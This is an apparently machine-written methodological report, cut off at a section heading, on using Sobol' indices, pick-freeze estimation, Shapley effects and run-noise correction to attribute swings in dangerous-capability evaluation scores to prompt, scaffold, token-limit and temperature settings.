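# Attributing Swings in Dangerous-Capability Scores to Prompts, Scaffolds and Sampling Settings with Corrected Cheap Proxies

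## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the settings that move their scores

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. It consists of a set of tasks, a rule for marking them and a score, usually the percentage of tasks the model completes. AI companies run these evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and specialist firms also run them.

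Cyber evaluations often use capture-the-flag tasks, which come from hacking competitions. The evaluators build an isolated computer system with a security weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, where only an intruder could read it. They give the model a description of the target and access to a command line. The model writes one command at a time, and software runs each command and returns the output, until the model submits a flag or reaches its token limit. A program then scores a correct flag as one and anything else as zero, so a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack scores the same as one that completes none.

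The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of these tasks that runs from beginner to expert level. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. That figure is an average over five attempts, each limited to 50 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). AISI also builds cyber ranges, which simulate a whole network, and has had to keep making them harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved its hardest range in every completed run.

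Companies and governments act on these scores. Before releasing a model, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must write a safety framework that sets out what triggers an evaluation and how they will reduce the risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Governments also test models built by others. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which includes a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. If a score is too low, a company may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

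### Elicitation and its settings

Scores can easily come out too low, because a model rarely shows its full ability when simply asked. Evaluators' efforts to draw out that ability are called elicitation. The usual techniques, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, include prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, and software that leads the model through a task in stages. AISI cites research in which the gains matched those from five to twenty times as much training compute. The EU code requires elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and must match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*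 treats some elicitation as an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model.

A setting is one elicitation choice that evaluators can vary, and a configuration is one complete combination of settings, such as a particular prompt, scaffold, token limit and temperature. The model stays fixed across configurations. The relevant settings fall into three families.

Prompt format covers the wording and layout of the instructions, which affect how the model interprets the task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large comparison of AI agents. One benchmark's prompt included an instruction not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then declined to answer even when they had found the right information, because they were not sure of it. This lowered their accuracy, so the score reflected their caution as well as their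 research skills.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps its memory and turns its text into actions. The tools determine what the model can do. Without a command line, it can describe an attack but cannot carry one out. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold's memory determines what the model still has available after several hundred commands. When the space fills up, a simple scaffold deletes the oldest messages, while a better one compresses them. Retry rules determine whether a failed step ends the attempt or leads to another try, and the token limit determines when the scaffold stops an unfinished attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model that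 succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, so raising the limit could take the same model across a threshold used in risk assessment.

Sampling settings govern how the model picks its words and how many chances it gets. At each step a language model gives every possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature, *T*, controls how evenly it spreads the probability:

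$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that even then two attempts can differ, because of factors such as how a provider's computers batch requests together. A related setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software draws only from the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

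The number of attempts affects scores differently, by changing what counts as success while leaving each attempt unchanged. Under pass@k, a model solves a task if any one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Two evaluators could therefore report 5% and 40% for the same behaviour.

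The International Network, a group of government bodies from countries including the UK and the US, also tells evaluators to record how much reasoning effort they requested, which company served the model and whether its safeguards were on. The same analysis could include any of these settings.

### Two scores for one model

The best-known example of the problem comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025), which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model long since overtaken by newer ones, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. The deliberately simple scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, and did not pick the best of several attempts. The model scored around 33% with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% for the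 best public scaffold known to use the same model.

Each figure is a correct score for one configuration. Someone deciding whether the model could replace a junior programmer would draw opposite conclusions from the two, and the same would be true for someone deciding whether a model could break into a hospital's network. A report that gives only one figure leaves the reader to guess how different the other might be.

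The cause of the 29-point gap is also unclear. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the top scaffolds typically differ from a plain one in several ways at once. They give the model more freedom of action or more computation, and they often build in knowledge of the benchmark, with separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Any of these differences might account for most of the gap. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a much smaller gap, 55% against 66% by January 2026. They suspected that people had put less work into eliciting good performance on it, so a small gap on a cyber evaluation may only reflect a lack of effort at elicitation.

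Newer work controls more variables. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect, and it falls to 14 if they count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. The plainest scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, so the comparison still varied more than one thing at once. Even so, the experiment shows that elicitation can matter for strong models too. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the data showed the opposite.

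### Why not test everything?

Changing one setting at a time from some starting point and watching the score is inexpensive, but it can mislead because the effect of one setting can depend on another. Kapoor and colleagues found a prompt and a scaffold that contradicted each other. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the agent could not find the answer, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as false. Models sometimes returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which counted as a wrong answer. Either instruction alone would have been harmless. Token limits and memory probably interact too. When AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens, it also added a tool that compressed the model's history so that the model could use the extra room. An evaluator who raised only the limit might have seen little gain and wrongly concluded that token limits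 hardly matter.

Evaluators would have to run every combination of settings to measure every interaction directly, and agent evaluations are too expensive for that. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at single tasks, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Each attempt cost less than two dollars on average, but an evaluation averaged $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, which has agents navigate live websites. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

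*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the costs by task. On the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the median was $3.26 a task, or $163 for a full run, and costs ranged from $0.08 to $32 a task depending on the model and the scaffold. Ndzomga also points out that the $40,000 paid for only one run of each configuration and at most two scaffolds per benchmark. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to distinguish the effect of a setting from chance.

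Even a modest grid of settings is expensive to run. Four prompt formats, three scaffolds, three token limits and three temperatures make 108 configurations. Running each five times takes 540 runs, which would cost about $88,000 at the median price of $163 per run, for one model on one benchmark of 50 tasks. At $1,600, the highest price Ndzomga records for a run of that benchmark, the total would be $864,000. Adding a fifth setting with three options would triple either total.

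None of those benchmarks tests cyberattacks, but the total is not much lower using AISI's figures for its own cyber tasks. An attempt at one of these tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. For a suite of 50 such tasks, the third of the grid that used the full limit would cost about $90,000. AISI likewise notes that single attempts are affordable and that the expense comes from needing many tasks and many repeats.

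### Dividing the swing from cheap runs

This leaves open whether evaluators can work out how much of the variance in a model's scores comes from each setting, and whether they can do so mostly from cheap runs. They might find, for instance, that the token limit accounts for half of the variance and temperature for almost none.

Attributing score swings to particular settings would help an evaluator with a fixed budget decide which settings to search carefully and which to leave at their defaults. It would also help when two laboratories publish different scores for the same model. Such differences are likely to continue, because consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said in January 2026.

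Engineers' standard tool for attributing variation in a model's output is Sobol' indices, which give the share of the variance that comes from each input, alone or in combination with others. To reduce the computation required, engineers can run an approximation that needs less computation, called the proxy, many times and the full model a few times under matching conditions, then use the matched pairs to correct the proxy's errors. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes current versions of this technique. In an AI evaluation, the proxy might be the same set of tasks with a tenth of the token limit.

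Researchers have already studied what makes AI evaluation scores vary. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) divides the differences among coding agents between the model, the scaffold and the pairing of the two, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds the benchmark and the task as sources. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the effects of test items, prompt variants and repeats, with the temperature and the model held fixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is closer to the subject of dangerous capabilities, but its benchmarks measure how safely a model behaves rather than what it can do. All four papers rely on full evaluations rather than cheap proxies.

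*X4Val* (2026) notes that researchers have used cheap correlated signals to reduce how much expensive human feedback language model evaluations need. The closest related work is *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether an update has made an AI agent worse. It runs a cheaper model alongside the expensive one and corrects for the difference, but it does not measure how much each setting contributes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* lists as an open problem whether cheaper runs can predict performance at high token limits, and says that the institute is working on methods.

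Searches in early December 2026 found no published study that calculates Sobol' indices for the elicitation settings of a dangerous-capability evaluation mainly from corrected proxy runs.

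## How variance shares are defined and calculated

Analysis of variance splits the variation in an experiment's outcome among the experiment's factors. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) traces the method to a 1923 study by Fisher and Mackenzie of how potato varieties respond to manure. In 1948 Hoeffding extended it from finite grids of factors to mathematical functions in general, and Ilya Sobol′ later turned the separate pieces of variation into indices. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), Sobol′ called the indices more or less evident and considered the breakthrough to be a way to estimate them from the function's values alone.

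In an AI evaluation, the function maps a configuration to a score. Nobody can write this function down, but the method only requires evaluators to run configurations and observe their scores.

### The score as a sum

Take an invented example. A model sits a cyber evaluation under three settings with two options each, coded −1 and +1. The prompt *p* is either terse or includes advice on planning, the scaffold *s* is either plain or full-featured, and the temperature *t* is either low or high. The score, in per cent, is

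$$\text{score} = 40 + 3p + 10s + t + 5ps$$

Assume for now that repeated runs of a configuration always give the same score, so that there is no run noise. The eight scores are then:

| Prompt | Scaffold | Low temperature (−1) | High temperature (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse (−1) | Plain (−1) | 31 | 33 |
| Planning (+1) | Plain (−1) | 27 | 29 |
| Terse (−1) | Full (+1) | 41 | 43 |
| Planning (+1) | Full (+1) | 57 | 59 |

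If every option is equally likely and the evaluators choose each setting independently, the mean score is 40. The other terms also come from averages. The four scores with the full scaffold average 50 and the four with the plain one average 30, so the scaffold alone moves the score 10 points above or below the mean. The last term, 5*ps*, is the interaction between prompt and scaffold. Scores with the planning prompt and the full scaffold average 58. The mean and the two separate effects add up to 40 + 3 + 10 = 53, and the other 5 points come from the interaction.

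Any score that depends on *d* settings splits up in the same way:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d)$$

Here *f₀* is the mean. Each single-setting term is the average score with that setting held at one option, minus the mean:

$$f_i(x_i) = E[f \mid x_i] - f_0$$

Each two-setting term is the average score with both settings held, minus everything already explained:

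$$f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = E[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_0$$

Higher-order terms follow the same pattern. With d settings, there are 2ᵈ − 1 terms besides the mean, so three settings give seven terms. In the example, three of these happen to be zero.

Subtracting averages in this way has a useful consequence, which Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, derive by squaring both sides and averaging. The squares survive and the cross-products vanish. Multiplying 10*s* by 5*ps*, for example, gives 50*p*, because *s*² is always 1, and 50*p* averages to zero. The variance is therefore a plain sum with one part for each term:

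$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1\dots d}$$

In the example this comes to 3² + 10² + 1² + 5², or 9 + 100 + 1 + 25 = 135.

### Main-effect and total-effect indices

The main-effect index of a setting is its own part of the variance divided by the whole:

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The total-effect index adds every interaction that involves the setting. Writing *x₋ᵢ* for all the settings except *i*,

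$$T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_{-i}])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

| Setting | Main-effect index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 9/135 = 6.7% | 34/135 = 25.2% |
| Scaffold | 100/135 = 74.1% | 125/135 = 92.6% |
| Temperature | 1/135 = 0.7% | 1/135 = 0.7% |

The interaction between prompt and scaffold accounts for the remaining 18.5%. The total-effect indices add up to 118.5% because the prompt and scaffold indices both include that interaction.

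*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains the main-effect index as the fraction of the variance that an evaluator could expect to remove by fixing the setting. With the scaffold fixed at "full", the variance of the remaining four scores is 65. With it fixed at "plain", the variance is 5. The average is 35, which is 100 less than the total variance of 135. This reduction is an average, and the variance that remains depends heavily on which scaffold the evaluator picks.

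A setting's total-effect index is the fraction of the score variance that remains, on average, when every other setting is known. Suppose someone knows the scaffold and the temperature but not the prompt. With the plain scaffold, the two possible scores are 4 points apart and have a variance of 4. With the full scaffold, they are 16 points apart and have a variance of 64. The average of these variances is 34, so the prompt's total-effect index is 25.2% of the total variance.

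An evaluator can use main effects to choose which setting to pin down first, but a small main effect can mislead when the choice is which settings to stop varying. Sobol′ gives the example of two chemical elements that matter little individually but a great deal in compounds containing both. The prompt's main effect of 6.7% might persuade an evaluator to use one prompt throughout, but the mean squared error between scores with a fixed prompt and those with a varying prompt would be 68, half the total variance. For temperature the error would be only 2, or 1.5% of the variance, so the evaluator can safely stop varying temperature here but not the prompt. Sobol′ proved that this error, as a share of the variance, is never smaller than the total-effect index, and that fixing a setting at a randomly chosen option gives at least an even chance of an error below three times the index.

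### What changing one setting at a time leaves out

The model can reach a score of 59, but an evaluator who changes one setting at a time can miss this. With the terse prompt, the plain scaffold and the low temperature, the model scores 31. Switching only the prompt lowers the score to 27, switching only the scaffold raises it to 41, and switching only the temperature raises it to 33. From those four runs, the evaluator would reasonably keep the terse prompt and change the other two settings, which gives a score of 43.

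The planning prompt lowers the score by 4 points in the plain scaffold and raises it by 16 in the full one. The four runs could not have revealed the gain because none of them combines the planning prompt with the full scaffold. An evaluator who started from the score of 59 and changed one setting at a time would see the 16-point gain but miss the 4-point loss. Measuring the interaction requires at least one run in which both settings have changed.

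Changing one setting at a time covers a smaller share of the possible configurations as the number of settings grows. In the previous section's grid of four settings and 108 configurations, it would cover ten. Saltelli and colleagues show this geometrically for continuous inputs. In three dimensions, the points reached by moving one input at a time from the centre of a cube lie within a sphere that fills about half of the cube. In ten dimensions, the corresponding sphere fills 0.25 per cent. They think modellers keep using the approach partly because it is easy to interpret, since if only one input moved, that input must have caused the change. However, this shows the input's effect only from the starting point the modeller chose.

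### Pick-freeze estimation

With only eight configurations, evaluators can run them all. When there are thousands, or when a setting such as temperature can take any value in a range, they have to sample. The standard method is pick-freeze, which *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes as freezing one or more inputs and picking the others at random.

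1. Draw *N* configurations at random and call them sample A. Draw another *N* independently and call them sample B. Pair the first configuration in A with the first in B, and so on.
2. For each setting, make a third list by copying sample A and replacing that one setting with its value from sample B.
3. Run the evaluation on every configuration in all the lists.
4. Compare each swapped configuration with its partner in A, from which it can differ in only the one setting. Then compare it with its partner in B, with which it shares that setting and otherwise has nothing in common except by chance.

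Suppose that a row of sample A has the planning prompt, the plain scaffold and the high temperature, and scores 29. The matching row of sample B has the terse prompt, the full scaffold and the low temperature, and scores 41. Replacing A's scaffold with B's raises A's score to 59. This 30-point increase is due to the scaffold, including its interaction with the prompt. The configurations that score 59 and 41 share only the scaffold, and both scores are above the mean of 40.

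Over many pairs, any tendency for the B scores and the swapped scores to rise and fall together must come from the scaffold they share. Their covariance, the average product of their differences from the mean, is therefore the scaffold's main-effect variance. In the example, both scores average 50 with the full scaffold and 30 with the plain one, each 10 points from the mean of 40, so the covariance is 10 × 10 = 100. The total effect is half the average squared difference between the A scores and the swapped scores. In half the pairs, the swap changes nothing because A and B already had the same scaffold. The score changes by 10 points in a quarter of the pairs and by 30 in the other quarter, so the total effect is ½ × (100 + 900)/4 = 125.

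Owen gives estimators of both quantities that are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. Let *aⱼ*, *bⱼ* and *cⱼ* be the scores in row *j* of sample A, sample B and the swapped list for setting *i*. The main-effect variance is

$$\hat V_i = \frac{2N}{2N-1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j c_j - \left(\frac{\bar b + \bar c}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{s_b^2 + s_c^2}{4N}\right]$$

where *b̄* and *c̄* are the means of the two lists, and *s_b²* and *s_c²* are their sample variances, calculated with *N* − 1 in the denominator. The total-effect variance is

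$$\hat V_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (a_j - c_j)^2$$

Dividing each estimate by an estimate of the overall variance gives the indices. This ratio can have a small bias even though its numerator is unbiased.

The extra terms in the first formula matter in small samples. *Covariance Expressions for Multi-Fidelity Sampling with Multi-Output, Multi-Statistic Estimators* (Dixon, Warner and colleagues, 2023) notes that a simpler version, which subtracts only the squared mean of one list, is too low on average by the total variance divided by *N*. With 100 pairs, the shortfall in the example would be 1.35. Temperature's true variance is 1, so its average estimate would be negative.

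Chance error is a bigger problem than bias. Another estimator, in *Saltelli Algorithm*, averages *bⱼ*(*cⱼ* − *aⱼ*), so it subtracts a third score instead of a squared mean. *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Owen, 2012) describes a further estimator, "Correlation 2", which multiplies *cⱼ* − *aⱼ* by the change in *bⱼ* when setting *i* takes a fresh random value. For the example with *N* = 100, the table gives the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the main-effect indices in percentage points, treating the overall variance as known.

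| Estimator | Temperature (true index 0.7%) | Scaffold (true index 74.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Owen's unbiased estimator | 10 | 7 |
| Saltelli | 4.4 | 48 |
| Saltelli, after subtracting 40 from every score | 1.2 | 11 |
| Correlation 2 | 0.13 | 17 |

No estimator is best for both settings. Correlation 2 does well on temperature because the two differences it multiplies are small, but those differences are large and variable when the setting is important. Owen found the same pattern in test functions. In one, Correlation 2 was over five times as efficient as the Saltelli-type estimator for an index of about 1%, after allowing for its extra runs, but only about three-quarters as efficient for an index of 16.5%. The table also shows why the scores need centring before the Saltelli formula is applied to them. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation under 12, most of the chance error comes from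 the mean.

Total effects are easier to estimate for unimportant settings. With the same 100 pairs, the standard error for temperature's total-effect index is only 0.07 percentage points, because the formula averages the squares of differences that never exceed 2 points. The total-effect index is also the right one for finding settings that can safely stay fixed.

Estimating both indices for every setting takes *N*(*d* + 2) evaluations, with *N* each for A, B and the *d* swapped lists. Correlation 2 needs another list for each setting, for a total of *N*(2*d* + 2). *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) gives the first formula as a reason why pick-freeze can be impractical for computationally demanding models with many inputs. With four settings and 100 pairs, that formula gives 600 evaluations. At $163 each, the median price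 of a coding-benchmark run in the previous section, they would cost about $98,000. This is more than five times the price of running the whole 108-configuration grid once.

A sample of 100 pairs would not be large either. Francom and Nachtsheim tried pick-freeze on a model of material strength with ten inputs and found relatively large uncertainty after nearly 1,000 runs. They did much better with an emulator, a statistical model fitted to the runs and then used in place of the original. Fitted to 1,000 runs, it matched the results of another method that used two million. It is unclear whether an emulator would do as well on AI scores, where a setting is often a choice between a few named scaffolds.

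### The shares depend on the chosen probabilities

Everything so far gives each option an equal chance. That was a choice, and changing it changes the answer, even though all eight scores stay the same. Suppose that evaluators use the full scaffold 90% of the time, or the plain one 90% of the time:

| | Equal chances | Full scaffold 90% | Plain scaffold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 135 | 95 | 47 |
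| Prompt, main effect | 6.7% | 51.6% | 2.1% |
| Scaffold, main effect | 74.1% | 37.9% | 76.6% |
| Temperature, main effect | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Prompt–scaffold interaction | 18.5% | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Prompt, total effect | 25.2% | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Scaffold, total effect | 92.6% | 47.4% | 95.7% |

When the full scaffold becomes the usual choice, the prompt goes from a minor influence to the largest one. The scaffold varies less, so its variance falls from 100 to 36. The prompt's average effect also grows, because the planning prompt now raises the score by 16 points nine times out of ten and lowers it by 4 the other time. The average gain is 14 points, or 7 either side of the mean, so the prompt's main-effect variance is 7² = 49. If the plain scaffold is the usual choice instead, the gains and losses nearly cancel and this variance falls to 1.

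Saying that the scaffold explains 74% of the variance makes no sense without saying which scaffolds were compared and how often each one came up. Adding a deliberately terrible prompt to the list would raise the prompt's share. Narrowing the range of token limits would usually lower the token limit's share. Saltelli and colleagues consider it desirable for a method to be sensitive to the range and shape of the input distribution, and this is true as long as the distribution fits the question being asked. An evaluator trying to explain why laboratories publish different scores should weight the options by how often laboratories use them. Someone worried about a skilled attacker should give little weight to scaffolds that no skilled attacker would use. Saltelli and colleagues also warn that modellers may adjust the input uncertainties until the output looks better, which is a good reason to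 publish the probabilities along with the shares.

### Settings that depend on one another

Splitting the variance neatly also requires the settings to be independent, and elicitation settings often are not. Suppose a memory option exists only in the full scaffold. The plain scaffold scores 30, and the full scaffold scores 45 with memory off and 55 with it on. Half of the runs use the plain scaffold, where memory counts as off, and a quarter use each version of the full scaffold. The mean is 40 and the variance is 112.5.

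Applying the main-effect formula anyway gives the scaffold a variance of 100 and memory a variance of 75. Together these make up 156% of the total variance, so the interaction would need an impossible variance of −62.5. The formula double counts because memory is only ever on in the better scaffold. Runs with memory average 55 and the rest average 35, but much of that 20-point gap comes from the scaffold. Pick-freeze also fails, because swapping settings between configurations can produce the plain scaffold with memory on, which doesn't exist.

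The simplest repair is to group the two settings into one with three options: plain, full without memory, and full with memory. All the formulas work again as long as the group is independent of the prompt and the temperature. Sobol′ defined both indices for groups as well as single variables, and *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) allows any random input, so the options can be names instead of numbers. Grouping also requires fewer runs, because *d* becomes the number of groups. However, the group gets only one share, so evaluators can't tell how much of it belongs to memory.

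Shapley effects keep the settings separate. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are settings, and the worth of a set of settings *u* is the variance explained by knowing them, *v*(*u*) = Var(*E*[*f* | *xᵤ*]). Each setting receives the amount that it adds to every possible set of the others, averaged with weights that treat all set sizes equally:

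$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{u \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\left[v(u \cup \{i\}) - v(u)\right]$$

When the settings are independent, this method divides each interaction equally among the settings involved. In the eight-score example, the prompt gets 15.9%, the scaffold 83.3% and temperature 0.7%. Francom and Nachtsheim point out that the shares still sum to the total variance when settings depend on one another. In the memory example, the scaffold adds 100 if it is counted first and 37.5 if it is counted second, for an average of 68.75, or 61.1% of the total variance. Memory gets the other 38.9%.

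That last figure may overstate memory's effect. Once the scaffold is known, memory explains only 12.5 of the 112.5, or 11.1%. The rest of its Shapley share comes from its association with a good scaffold. If memory did nothing, and the full scaffold scored 50 with or without it, memory would still receive 16.7%. Francom and Nachtsheim describe the division among correlated inputs as equitable, and perhaps it is, but an evaluator deciding whether to spend a week improving the memory tool needs to know what the tool does. Shapley effects also require the explained variance for every subset of settings. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) counts 2ᵈ*N* evaluations to estimate all of these by pick-freeze, or 1,600 for four settings and 100 pairs.

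When an option has no effect outside one scaffold, a simpler solution is to vary it independently in every configuration. Evaluators can turn memory on or off with either scaffold, even though it has no effect in the plain one. All four combinations then exist, with scores of 30, 30, 45 and 55, and the settings are independent again. The variance is still 112.5, of which the scaffold accounts for 88.9%, memory for 5.6% and their interaction for 5.6%. Memory's total-effect index is 11.1%, the same as the share it explained once the scaffold was known. This method does not help when a combination cannot run, such as one with a token limit higher than the provider allows. Grouping is safer in those cases.

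## Separating the effect of settings from run-to-run noise

So far, each of the eight configurations has had a single fixed score. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity for Discrete Fracture Network* (2023) points out that statisticians developed Sobol' indices for such models, in which identical inputs give identical outputs. AI evaluations rarely behave this way. When tokens are drawn at random, an agent can issue a different command early in a task and end up attempting a quite different attack.

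Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, partly because of the request batching mentioned earlier. Batching can change how the computers round their arithmetic, and if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen and therefore the text that follows. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran reasoning methods 30 times per configuration and compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The range of the middle half of the scores was about as wide at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

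### How run noise distorts the indices

Suppose that the evaluation has 40 equally difficult tasks and that the model attempts each one once. The eight scores in the example are now true success rates, the averages that endless repeats would settle on. If the success rate is *q* and the attempts are independent, the variance of a score from *n* attempts, in squared percentage points, is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{run}} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

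For the configuration with a true score of 31%, the noise variance is 10,000 × 0.31 × 0.69 / 40 = 53.5, so a single run typically misses the true score by about 7 points. The noise variance is lowest, 49, at a score of 27% and highest, 61, at 43% and 57%. Its average over the eight configurations is 56.6. An evaluator would therefore see a variance of 135 + 56.6 = 191.6 across randomly chosen configurations.

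Noise distorts the total-effect index most. Pick-freeze calculates this index from half the average squared difference between two scores, each with its own noise. The two noise terms add 2 × 56.6 to the average squared difference, so temperature's total-effect variance rises by half of that, from 1 to 57.6, and its index becomes 57.6/191.6, or 30%. With ten runs per task, the noise variance is a tenth as large, and the index is (1 + 5.7)/(135 + 5.7), or 4.7%.

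| Index | True value | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, total effect | 25.2% | 47.3% | 28.2% |
| Scaffold, total effect | 92.6% | 94.8% | 92.9% |
| Temperature, total effect | 0.7% | 30.1% | 4.7% |
| Prompt, main effect | 6.7% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Scaffold, main effect | 74.1% | 52.2% | 71.1% |
| Temperature, main effect | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

An evaluator who believed the 30% figure would waste compute searching over temperatures that hardly matter. Even with ten runs per task, the index is more than six times too high, and it would take 57 runs to reduce the noise to the size of temperature's true effect.

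Noise shrinks main effects instead, because pick-freeze estimates them by dividing the covariance of two separately run scores by the total variance. The noise in the two scores is unrelated, so it averages out of the covariance but still inflates the total variance. But if evaluators use a plain grid, running each of the eight configurations once and using those eight scores for everything, each of the seven terms picks up an eighth of the noise variance, about 7. Temperature's main effect then comes out at about 4% rather than 0.7%.

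### Subtracting the noise

If two runs of one configuration score 33% and 43%, only noise can explain the gap. Half the squared difference, 50 in this case, is an estimate of the run noise, and averaging such estimates over many configurations gives a good one. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), a study of how infections spread from contaminated surroundings, writes the relationship for scores averaged over *K* runs as

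$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{observed}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \frac{1}{K}\,E[\sigma^2_{\text{run}}]$$

and subtracts the last term before calculating the indices. In the example, 191.6 − 56.6 gives back the true variance of 135. Total-effect variances need the same subtraction, so temperature's is 57.6 − 56.6 = 1, and its index is 0.7% again.

Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, reach the same answer by another route. They add an imaginary input, the random seed, which is the number that starts a random-number generator. Changing it has no effect except to produce fresh noise, so its total-effect index, *T*ₛₑₑd, is the noise's share of the observed variance. The corrected indices are

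$$S_i = \frac{S_i^{\text{noisy}}}{1 - T_{\text{seed}}}, \qquad T_i = \frac{T_i^{\text{noisy}} - T_{\text{seed}}}{1 - T_{\text{seed}}}$$

Here the seed's index is 56.6/191.6, or 29.55%, and temperature's noisy index is 30.07%. Dividing the difference of 0.52% by 0.7045 gives the true value, 0.74%. Estimating the seed's index only requires running sample A a second time, which raises the number of evaluations in pick-freeze from *N*(*d* + 2) to *N*(*d* + 3).

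Kotlyarov and Prikhodko derive these formulas for noise whose distribution does not depend on the inputs. Pass/fail scores break that condition, since the noise here ranges from 49 to 61. The algebra still works whenever the noise averages zero within each configuration, which is true by definition if the target is the average score.

Chance error is harder to remove. With 100 pairs, the standard error of temperature's total-effect index was 0.07 percentage points without run noise, but it is about 7 points with one run per task, even after the correction. An evaluator could easily get an estimate of −5% or +8%. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko also found that correction removed most of the bias in their test functions but made the estimates more variable. Ten runs per task reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points, while ten times as many pairs with one run per task reduce it only to about 2.3.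 Repeated runs help more here because they reduce the noise before the formula squares it.

### Holding the seed fixed

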